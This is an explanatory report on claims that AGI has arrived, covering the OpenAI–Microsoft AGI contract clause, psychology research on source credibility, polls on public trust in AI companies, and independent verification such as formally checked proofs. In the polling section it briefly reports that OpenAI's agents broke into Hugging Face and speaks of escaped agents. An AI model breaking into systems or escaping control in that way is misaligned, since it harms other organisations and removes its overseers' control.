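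Over seven years, the companies tried to determine whether AGI had arrived, first with a sum of money and then with a panel of judges, before using calendar dates that made the question irrelevant. Dates such as the end of 2030 don't measure what AI can do, but the companies can easily agree on when they have passed.

The change also made AGI easier to declare. When Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, he could add that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. Under the October terms, the panel would have had to review a formal declaration. Ending the clause removed a financial reason for OpenAI to exaggerate, but it also removed the only outside check OpenAI had agreed to in advance.

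### Whether AGI was really the problem

OpenAI may have given up the AGI clause for ordinary commercial reasons, as one item in a larger bargain. The Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) presents the April agreement as the latest step in loosening a close partnership. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business, according to Directions on Microsoft. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and it knew how long OpenAI would keep paying it.

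A made-up example shows what the clause might have been worth to OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI expected to pay Microsoft $10 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, and thought there was a 50% chance that the panel would verify AGI at the end of 2028. Verification would save it the last two payments, so the clause would be worth 0.5 × $20 billion = $10 billion, and OpenAI should give it up only for something worth more than that.

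Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI got a good deal for giving up the clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue up to a cap, which the companies didn't specify. A low cap could easily have been worth more to OpenAI than the clause, so its willingness to give the clause up is only weak evidence that it doubted AGI was near. It could also have believed AGI was near but doubted that it could persuade the panel.

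The commercial explanation probably accounts for the timing, since Amazon's investment made the old exclusive arrangement hard to keep. It doesn't fully explain why the companies dropped the AGI clause, because in October they had renegotiated Microsoft's stake, its access to research and its hold over OpenAI's cloud business, and had still kept AGI as a trigger. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot summarises, disagreement about what AGI meant also helped make the 2025 negotiations so bitter.

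Because the term AGI is vague, neither company could predict when the payments would stop, and either might have had to go to court to find out. Businesses can accept a contract that depends on an uncertain event if they trust someone to decide when it has happened. Drug companies, for example, often agree to pay a partner when a regulator approves a new medicine. Neither side knows in advance whether the regulator will approve it, but both will know if it does.

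## How people judge a claim from an interested source

Most people who hear that AGI has arrived have no trusted authority to ask, unlike the partners in a pharmaceutical deal, who can wait for a regulator they both trust. They have to decide how far to believe the speaker. Psychologists have studied this kind of decision since the 1940s, mostly using claims unrelated to AI.

### Expertise and trustworthiness

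Source credibility is a listener's judgement of a speaker's expertise and honesty. Listeners need a speaker to have both. An expert who misleads people is an unreliable guide, and so is a sincere person who doesn't know the subject, as the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe explains in a passage quoted in LibreTexts' *Persuasive Strategies Related to the Source*.

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) compare expertise to the slope of a line and bias to its intercept, the height at which the line starts. Suppose a used-car salesman knows exactly what every car is worth but adds $1,000 to each estimate. His estimates still rise and fall with the true values, and a buyer who knows about the $1,000 can subtract it to get the true value. A passer-by who guesses $8,000 for every car has no reason to mislead anyone, but the buyer learns nothing from the guesses.

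Greg Brockman is more like the salesman, with inside knowledge and a company to promote. But listeners can't correct for his bias in the same way, because they don't know how large it is and he gave them an opinion rather than a number. OpenAI's staff know the most about what Astra can do, but a psychologist such as Alison Gopnik may know more than they do about what should count as general intelligence.

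People can discount a claim without thinking the speaker is lying. The psychologist Laura Wallace and her colleagues gave students a made-up story in which one aid worker, Roger, recommended sending aid to a place called Rutu. According to Science 2.0's *Fake News Or Just Bias Different From Our Own*, students who learned that Roger had once worked there still thought he was trustworthy, expert and likable, but they found his recommendation less credible. Wallace told Courthouse News that, similarly, most people think grandparents are honest but don't rely on a grandmother's opinion that her grandson is the best soccer player around.

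### The same article from Oppenheimer and from *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed questions. One was whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. The students could not check the answer themselves, just as most people today cannot check a claim about AGI. Some students read that the author was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Others read that the same article came from *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. About 94% of the class considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

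Each article had two versions that argued opposite sides, and either source could plausibly have written either version. The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what they thought was an unrelated survey. They gave them again straight after reading and four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who were present all three times:

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
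|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the facts, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net change of opinion towards the article, straight after | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Net change of opinion towards the article, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

Students learned the facts about equally well from trusted and untrusted sources, but at first they were much more likely to change their minds if they trusted the source. The net change is the percentage of cases in which students moved towards the article's view, minus the percentage in which they moved away from it. On atomic submarines, it was 36% when the source was Oppenheimer and zero when it was *Pravda*.

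The students' prior beliefs mattered about as much as the source. They considered a conclusion justified in 50% of cases when they trusted the source but hadn't already agreed with the conclusion, and in 51% when they distrusted the source but had already agreed. People who already think AGI is here will probably find Brockman's reasoning better than other people do, whatever they think of OpenAI.

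By the fourth week, the advantage of the trusted sources had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss thought students still remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with their sources, and so stopped discounting the ones from sources they distrusted. Psychologists call this delayed gain in persuasion the "sleeper effect".

Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and his colleagues found that it appeared much more reliably when people learned about the source after reading the message. That fits the Yale experiment, in which the source's name came at the end of each article. *The continued influence effect and situation models* offers an explanation. People who know early that a source is unreliable build that doubt into their understanding of the events. People who find out later store the doubt separately, and its connection to the events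 fades. The researchers expected 45 minutes to be long enough for the connection to fade.

*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that warnings on fake news can wear off over time. A reader might see the headline "Welcome to the AGI era" and learn only in the last paragraph that the company is about to sell shares. The reader may doubt the claim at first, but a month later remember it and forget the reason for doubting it.

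The main finding, that people believe trusted sources more, has held up better than the sleeper effect. In 2004 Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research and found that credible sources were usually more persuasive. But Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found in *The persuasive effects of source credibility* that high credibility could help persuasion, hinder it or make no difference, apparently depending on what the listener already thought.

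Using famous names also makes it hard to isolate the effect of trustworthiness, because Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in much else, including their politics and their knowledge of physics. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022), in *When Do Sources Persuade?*, avoided this problem by inventing a news outlet called 24hr Nation. Of the 2,497 Americans who began the study, some saw evidence that the outlet was excellent, such as a prize for independent journalism, others saw evidence that it was terrible, and a third group saw only its name and logo. Participants later read opinion pieces from the outlet.

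The bad reports lowered trust in the outlet by about half a point on a five-point scale, and participants still trusted it less about six days later. But the outlet's reputation had no consistent effect on how persuasive its articles were. Reputation made no measurable difference for an article about a little-known employment policy. An article in favour of tariffs moved readers 0.38 points towards its view if they had seen the good reports and 0.18 points away if they had seen none, but the bad reports may also have made it more persuasive. So a company that improves its reputation may gain trust without convincing many more people that it has built AGI.

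### Speaking against one's own interest

People seem more likely to believe a claim when they would expect the speaker to avoid making it. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this with a newspaper interview in which a criminal gave his opinion of the courts. According to Aronson's later book *The Social Animal*, the criminal was as persuasive as a respected public official when he argued for tougher courts, but he persuaded nobody when he argued for more lenient ones, and students even moved slightly the other way. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* explains that people generally trust speakers more when the speakers seem to have nothing to gain.

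*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a 1978 experiment in which Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at how listeners reach this judgement. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. The experimenters varied whether he had previously sided with industry or with environmentalists, and whether his audience was likely to agree with him.

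Listeners noticed two kinds of bias. If the lawyer had an environmentalist background, they thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If he was speaking to environmentalists and people who depended on tourism, listeners suspected he was telling his audience what it wanted to hear, which is a reporting bias. Both made him less persuasive. He was more persuasive when his background or audience would have pushed him the other way, because listeners then had reason to think the facts had convinced him.

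Critics of AI leaders mostly accuse them of reporting bias, such as exaggerating to raise money. Knowledge bias, in which the speaker's own beliefs are skewed, may matter just as much. Someone who has spent ten years trying to build AGI, among colleagues with the same goal, could sincerely believe it has arrived before it has, and checking whether they are lying would not reveal the mistake.

Wood lists nine earlier studies, including the one about the criminal, in which speakers who defied expectations generally persuaded people more. In one experiment, though, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was just as persuasive as one they had no expectations about. Wood also suspected that the effect had a limit, because listeners may look for some other explanation of why a speaker made a claim if it is very far from what they believe. Someone who thinks AGI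 is impossible might therefore decide that even a reluctant witness was confused.

Before listeners can judge a claim about AI this way, they have to work out the speaker's interest, which isn't always obvious. Satya Nadella's remark early in 2026 that AGI wasn't "anywhere close" might seem to go against his interest in selling AI, but it also suited Microsoft because of the AGI clause in its contract with OpenAI. A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his interest, unless the listener thinks such warnings help to sell AI.

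### Recognising a sales pitch

In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which describes what people do when they realise that somebody is trying to persuade them. Listeners draw on what they know about the topic, the speaker and the tactics persuaders use. A shopper who hears "this is the last one in stock" may at first take it as information about the stock, but once they recognise it as a common sales line, they use it to judge the seller instead.

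People who recognise a persuasion tactic often discount the message, but they may still accept it if they think the tactic is fair or the product is good. Other people may not notice the tactic at all. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people were less likely to suspect a salesperson's motives when their minds were busy with something else.

A textbook published by Macmillan reports that people are harder to persuade on issues they care about if they know in advance that someone intends to persuade them. It also describes a 1962 study in which participants overheard two graduate students talking. Participants were more likely to be persuaded if they thought the students didn't know anyone was listening. If people treat AI companies the same way, a leaked memo announcing AGI would convince more of them than a press release with the same words, and a company could leak such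 a memo on purpose.

Other evidence is less clear. During the Second World War, a US Army film changed fewer opinions among soldiers who thought it was propaganda. But Hovland and Weiss pointed out that some people may be suspicious of everything they see, so thinking the film was propaganda may not have been what kept these soldiers from changing their minds.

Speakers can also make people less suspicious by admitting weaknesses. In The Straits Times, Parmy Olson mentions research going back to the 1940s that found such admissions make an argument more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. Brockman's description of AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" may have been both honest and persuasive to reporters.

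### False alarms

If companies keep announcing AGI too early, people may ignore the announcement that turns out to be right. The same could happen with warnings about dangerous models. Some of the best evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings, because about three quarters of those in the United States are false.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar ones killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms (roughly the difference between an average area and one with unusually many) went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This suggests that people had stopped taking the warnings seriously.

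In a 2019 study, by contrast, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the local false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people would take shelter. People mostly didn't know the rate, and they overestimated how accurate warnings were. Deaths are a better measure of behaviour than survey answers, but areas differ in ways that the economists may not have fully allowed for. False alarms probably do some harm, though the harm isn't inevitable.

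False alarms are harder to identify for AGI than for tornadoes. Everyone can see when a tornado hasn't come, but people still disagree about whether Jensen Huang's March 2026 claim was wrong. The claim could therefore reduce his credibility with sceptics but not with people who think AGI is here. Claims with deadlines are easier to judge. Olson reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who formerly led Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in February 2026 that AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months. By August 2027 it should be fairly clear whether he was right.

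### Distrust is different from believing the opposite

Even a listener who gives Brockman's word no weight has no reason to conclude from it that OpenAI hasn't built AGI. If he would make the claim whether or not it was true, the claim isn't evidence either way.

The Yale students mostly didn't take a distrusted source's claim as evidence for the opposite view. Even immediately after they read the articles, their opinions had moved slightly towards those sources' views overall, although on one topic, a steel shortage, they had moved slightly away. Every student saw a source's name, so the experiment can't show how persuasive the articles would have been without one.

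*Pravda* could also have been right. Some of the students read under its name that a practical atomic submarine was possible, and only a few years later, in January 1955, the US Navy's first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea. The students had good reason to distrust the newspaper, but that gave them very little evidence about whether such a submarine could be built.

### Experiments on claims about AI

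To test directly how much the speaker matters, researchers could show people the same announcement of AGI, attribute it at random to the developer, a university or a government institute, and ask how much they believe it. No published experiment seems to have done this, and experiments that vary the speaker for any other claim about AI are also hard to find.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) randomly assigned people to read about AI in language that either did or didn't make it sound human, while another group read articles about severe risks to society. It compared people's views before and after reading. This design can isolate the effect of wording, and a similar one could test the effect of the speaker.

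*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk about whether AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates more. The study shows that an event can change what an audience says about AI. But people who choose to attend a talk like this aren't typical of the public, and the study didn't compare speakers, so it can't show how much of the change depended on who was speaking.

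The older experiments suggest that people would believe a university more readily than a company selling the system. That is only a guess, and some people may distrust universities or governments more than they distrust OpenAI.

### Other routes to belief

Many people will form an opinion about AGI without paying much attention to Brockman or Huang. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) helps to explain who pays attention to the arguments and who to the person making them. Participants read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable source. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the source's likability made no difference to them. Those who didn't were influenced more by whether they liked the source.

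A programmer whose job is at risk has more reason to examine the evidence for AGI than someone who sees a headline on the way to work. But if the evidence is secret or too technical to follow, even the programmer may have to judge the speaker instead.

People can try the released models themselves, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on a company's honesty. But AI is better at some tasks than others, so how well it does one person's work may be a poor guide to what it can do elsewhere. People may also be using older or cheaper models than the ones the companies are talking about.

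According to Macmillan's textbook, people become more confident about a matter of fact when someone unlike them agrees, because a similar person may share their biases or have seen the same faulty information. On questions of taste, they are influenced more by people like themselves. An engineer who thinks Astra is AGI should therefore learn more from a nurse who has reached the same conclusion than from another engineer on the same team. However, whether something is AGI is only partly a matter of fact.

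News coverage brings the claim to people who never hear the original speech. It can also repeat the claim many times, and people tend to find statements more believable when they have seen them before. *The Trajectory of Truth* discusses the possibility that this happens because people forget where they first saw a statement and attribute it to another, more credible source. Ten articles about Brockman's remark could therefore feel like ten pieces of evidence, even if half of them disagreed with him.

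Political loyalty may be stronger than any of these influences. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess found that a news outlet's reputation had little consistent effect, but they note much stronger evidence that people follow politicians from their own party. In one study they cite, endorsements from leading Republicans made Republican voters more willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19. If American party leaders took opposite sides on whether AGI had arrived, many voters would probably follow them, including voters who had never used the system.

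## What polls show about trust in AI companies and belief in their claims

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, including 45% who had none. Another 24% had some trust or a lot. The poll was published on 30 September, less than four weeks after Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

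Many Americans evidently distrust people at AI companies but still share their fear about AI. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger that people inside the companies had been warning about all month. The poll therefore doesn't show that three quarters of Americans reject whatever Brockman says about AI.

### How much people trust the companies

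Other polls from 2026 also found low trust, though their questions differed. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so it is only partly about companies like OpenAI.

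In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine executives to handle AI responsibly. According to the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, 65% distrusted Satya Nadella, about 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, and about 75% distrusted Dario Amodei. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, was the most distrusted, at 81%.

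These figures are less reliable than they look. TechSpot reports that 19% trusted Karp. Together with the 81% who did not, that makes 100%, so the published results leave no room for people who had never heard of him. A January poll for the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) included a "no opinion" option. Of about 1,800 respondents, 44% had no opinion of Altman, 26% viewed him favourably and 30% unfavourably. In *My hobby*, the blogger nablatheta describes paying a polling company to ask Americans what Altman was known for, and only 36% knew. Some of the 70% of young people who told pollsters they distrust Altman probably don't know who he is and are judging him by their opinion of technology executives in general.

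In 2024, Pew found almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans in their confidence in AI companies, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in them. Democrats might therefore respond less favourably than Republicans to an announcement of AGI.

People trust some other sources more than AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. For guidance on AI safety, they favoured university researchers, international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it had an interest in the result. Government isn't an obvious alternative, since 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in it to regulate AI effectively.

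### Why people can distrust the leaders and share their fear

The fear showed up in other polls that September. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The Blaze's figures add up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right, although it stressed how closely the two sides agreed.

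Most adults in the Quinnipiac poll who were concerned about human survival also distrusted AI company leaders. The poll found that 73% were concerned and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of adults must have given both answers.

One explanation is that people already had this fear before the warnings. In March 2025, 37% of 1,132 US citizens polled by YouGov (2025) were concerned about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In Lakshya Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026). Both polls came before Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

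The questions were too different for the rise from 37% to 73% to show that concern doubled. It is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, and 15% chose it.

Questions that pollsters repeat over time are a better guide to what changed. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online, finishing on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a rise no larger than the poll's margin of error. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. So weeks of alarming news seem to have barely moved people's general view of AI. The warnings could still have raised fear of extinction, which neither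 question covered.

Real incidents may also have added to people's fear of AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people had a reason to worry that didn't depend on trusting any executive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But in the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. The second figure would probably be higher if escaped agents were the main source of the fear.

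People who discount everything Altman says could also have heard the warning from someone they trusted. The Straits Times mentions that Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, on the right, had both called for the federal government to act.

The polls are less clear on whether executives gained credibility by seeming to speak against their own interests. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, but that doesn't show they believed the companies. In August, when Amodei's company was already known for its warnings, young people distrusted him slightly more than Altman. This is weak evidence against a gain in credibility, because Amodei hadn't yet called for the slowdown and many of the young people may not have known who he was. No published poll seems to have asked people whether an executive's warning changed their mind or whether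 they took it for marketing.

Pew, Gallup and Generation Lab all asked whether companies or their leaders would behave responsibly, not whether their statements about AI were true, which mostly resolves the apparent paradox. Someone who thinks the owner of a nuclear power station is careless will worry more about an accident. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A person could even distrust Altman because they believe his claims about how powerful AI will be, and think that someone who expects this shouldn't be building it so quickly.

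People may not hold these fears very firmly, though. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two. Perhaps they felt they could do nothing about it, or perhaps they said "likely" without having thought much about it.

### What people think AI can do

A person who distrusts Brockman may already think highly of his product. YouGov asked 1,110 US citizens in July 2026 whether AI thinks better or worse than the average person. A third (33%) said better, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse. The answers depended on the kind of question AI has to handle:

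| Questions that require | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

AI's lead on complex reasoning is too small to be sure of, because each figure has a margin of error of about four points. People who said they used AI a lot rated it higher on all three than people who rarely or never used it. They may have learned what it can do by using it, or they may use it more because they were already impressed by it.

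YouGov also asked about particular people, and 52% said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say so, and both groups rated AI more highly against the other party's members than against their own party's. Some respondents were probably using the question to insult politicians they disliked, so their answers are weak evidence of what they think of AI.

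An earlier survey by YouGov (2026), of 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April, is more useful because it asked about specific work. It compared AI with people who do each task professionally, both now and a decade from now. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, at least as good as the professionals:

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
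| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Running a business | 29% | 33% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

In March, Huang told Lex Fridman that AGI was here, using a definition based on running a technology company. In a poll soon afterwards, 52% of Americans said AI was worse than professionals at running a business, and 12% said it was better.

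The second column is more surprising than the first because people expected AI to be hardly any better in 2036 than in 2026, except at driving and perhaps diagnosis. They may expect progress to stop, or they may have given similar answers for both years because they were filling in a long list. Either way, their answers are hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which reports that 49% of respondents expected "expert-level AI" within two years.

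The institute's description of expert-level AI included managing corporate strategy and doing original research without human guidance, so it was at least as demanding as YouGov's list. But the institute also told respondents that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on such a system. People who read this will probably expect the system sooner than people who have to judge each ability for themselves.

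Gallup found that Americans' opinion of AI's abilities rose gradually as the technology improved. In 2026 they still thought AI did worse than people on every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023, but the share who thought so had fallen by seven percentage points for driving a car and by five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now considered AI about as good as people rather than better.

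All these surveys came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and YouGov's also came before Astra. People might rate AI's scientific research more highly now, although many probably haven't heard of the hypothesis.

### How pollsters choose people and questions

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer online surveys for rewards. It picks a group that resembles the population in age, education, past votes and other characteristics, then weights the answers so that people from under-represented groups count for more. In its March 2025 survey, the weights ranged from 0.052 to 6.062, so one person's answers could count more than 100 times as much as another's.

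Weighting works well if panel members think like other people of the same age, education and politics. That assumption is risky for questions about AI, because people who fill in online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than people who don't, even when the two groups match on everything YouGov measures. People without internet access can't take part.

The Quinnipiac University Poll calls random phone numbers, and Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. In a May 2026 poll, Quinnipiac's live interviewers reached 1,316 adults on landlines and mobile phones. These methods have weaknesses, since most people ignore calls from strangers. But polls that recruit by telephone, by post and online all find that most Americans distrust AI companies, so the recruitment method probably doesn't explain the result.

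A poll's published margin of error covers only chance differences between samples. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in June and July. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 0.98 ÷ √1,320, or 2.7 percentage points. Weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67, which raised the margin to 2.7 × √1.67, or about 3.5 points. No such formula covers the error from a badly worded question, which can be much larger.

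In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 76% trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever. A couple of weeks later, 45% told YouGov that they had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information, and 47% had a fair amount or a great deal. The gap comes from the polls' different answer options rather than a change in opinion. Someone who trusts AI "some of the time" counts as doubtful in the first poll but could easily say "a fair amount" in the second.

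### Whether people think AGI has arrived

No published poll seems to have asked Americans since September whether AGI has arrived, so their reaction to Brockman's declaration has to be inferred. The most direct evidence is from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, when Dupont, Wride and colleagues asked 2,052 US adults when human-level AGI would arrive. Their report, *What does the public think about AI?* (2023), gives the share who thought it already had as 21% in one place and 28% in another. Most experts at the time would have disagreed that it had arrived.

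Many of these people may have had an easier test in mind than the experts did. Asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, 47% chose holding a conversation, which chatbots could already do in 2023. Fewer chose being creative (43%) or discovering a new scientific idea (40%), and 12% said an AI could never be as smart as a human.

Two years later, 13% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people, and a further 47% thought it was likely to become so eventually. Being more intelligent than people is a higher standard than matching them, so the 13% figure doesn't mean that belief in AGI had fallen. Answers again seem to have depended heavily on the wording. When nablatheta described superhuman AI to Americans in mid-2025 and asked whether it would ever be possible, only 25% said yes, rising to 35% about half a year later.

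Many people wouldn't know what Brockman was claiming. In Morning Consult's earlier survey, *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up*, three in five adults said they had seen, heard or read at least something about artificial general intelligence, at a time when two in three had never used AI tools. But people tend to overstate what they know when a pollster supplies the phrase. At a major AI research conference in late 2024, nablatheta asked 38 people what "AGI" stood for, and only 63% could say. After informally asking people in the street, nablatheta guessed that the share of ordinary Americans who knew would round down to zero.

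That guess is probably too pessimistic for late 2026. In April, YouGov (2026) found that 34% of Americans could identify what "LLM" (large language model) stands for, with 60% of the youngest adults and 18% of baby boomers able to do so. "AGI" has been in more headlines than "LLM". Still, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) found that 44% of Americans hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. People elsewhere may know even less. In a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI of any kind, and 14% had heard nothing.

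Brockman's declaration probably left many people with no opinion, because they didn't know the term or hadn't seen the news. Others could distrust AI leaders and still agree that AI is roughly as intelligent as a person, without taking Brockman's word for it. In July, 58% of Americans thought AI was at least as good at thinking as the average person, and in September, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. If both polls describe the same public, at least 32% of Americans hold both views (58 + 74 − 100).

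Those who did believe him might not have been pleased. In an earlier YouGov poll in Britain, 43% of people thought human-level AI would make society worse and 26% thought it would make society better. Many people would therefore consider an announcement of AGI bad news, even if the company presented it as a triumph.

The date of AGI's arrival may have surprised the public less than the experts. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which Americans collectively gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2026, much earlier than experts expected at the time.

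## What evidence or authority could make a claim credible

Most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, so a declaration of AGI would be more convincing if it didn't rest on those leaders' word. Scientists often face the same problem, because few outsiders can check a discovery in physics themselves. Outsiders have good reason to believe a scientific claim when the scientists said beforehand what would count as success, others have checked the result independently, and the people judging it have nothing to gain from the answer.

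### The Higgs boson and cold fusion

Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, as part of an explanation of why other particles have mass. On 4 July 2012 two teams at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced that they had found a new particle that looked like it. The teams, ATLAS and CMS, had built separate detectors and analysed separate data.

By convention, particle physicists don't claim a discovery until a signal reaches five sigma. If the particle didn't exist, chance alone would produce a signal that strong only about once in 3.5 million tries. The two teams that discovered the Higgs boson also fixed their methods before looking at the part of the new data where it might appear, so they couldn't adjust the analysis to get the answer they hoped for.

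A strict statistical threshold isn't enough by itself. In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment measured particles that seemed to travel faster than light, at about six sigma. The main cause was a loose fibre-optic cable. The ATLAS and CMS teams both wanted to find the Higgs boson, so neither was neutral, but a loose cable in one detector couldn't have produced a signal in the other. The teams were also rivals, and each would have been glad to catch the other's mistake.

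The teams also waited until March 2013, when they had measured more of the new particle's properties, to call it a Higgs boson. In 2012 they had said only that it was consistent with the Higgs boson.

The announcement of cold fusion went differently. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. They hadn't yet published a paper, so other scientists had to work partly from news reports.

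A few laboratories quickly announced that they had confirmed the result. A team at Georgia Tech withdrew its confirmation within days after discovering that its neutron detector was reacting to heat. Most careful attempts found nothing, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy said the evidence was unpersuasive.

Pons and Fleischmann were respected chemists and may well have been sincere when they claimed to have achieved cold fusion. Their claim failed because physicists knew that fusion producing so much heat should also have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby. When Greg Brockman said he thought AGI had arrived, there was no agreed observation, like the missing neutrons, that could have shown he was wrong.

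### A proof that doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI

Outsiders can check some of AI companies' claims very thoroughly. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every known force except gravity, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that nobody had shown that the mathematics holds together without approximations. Showing this is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and it remained unsolved.

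OpenAI's model wrote the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, and OpenAI then had it translated into about a million lines of Lean. The program that checks Lean code, including the code for the Riemann proof, gives a result that does not depend on OpenAI's honesty or on whether it is about to sell shares.

However, the program can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one in the press release, so people have to compare the two statements. For example, someone could announce a proof that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, but supply correct code proving only that there are infinitely many primes.

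Five physicists checked whether the theory in OpenAI's proof was Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, describe this comparison as the hard part of their job. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish the match. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed, and on 10 November it declared itself satisfied. Its members said they didn't claim to fully understand the long written proof. They could still accept the result because the computer had checked the steps and they had confirmed what the proof established.

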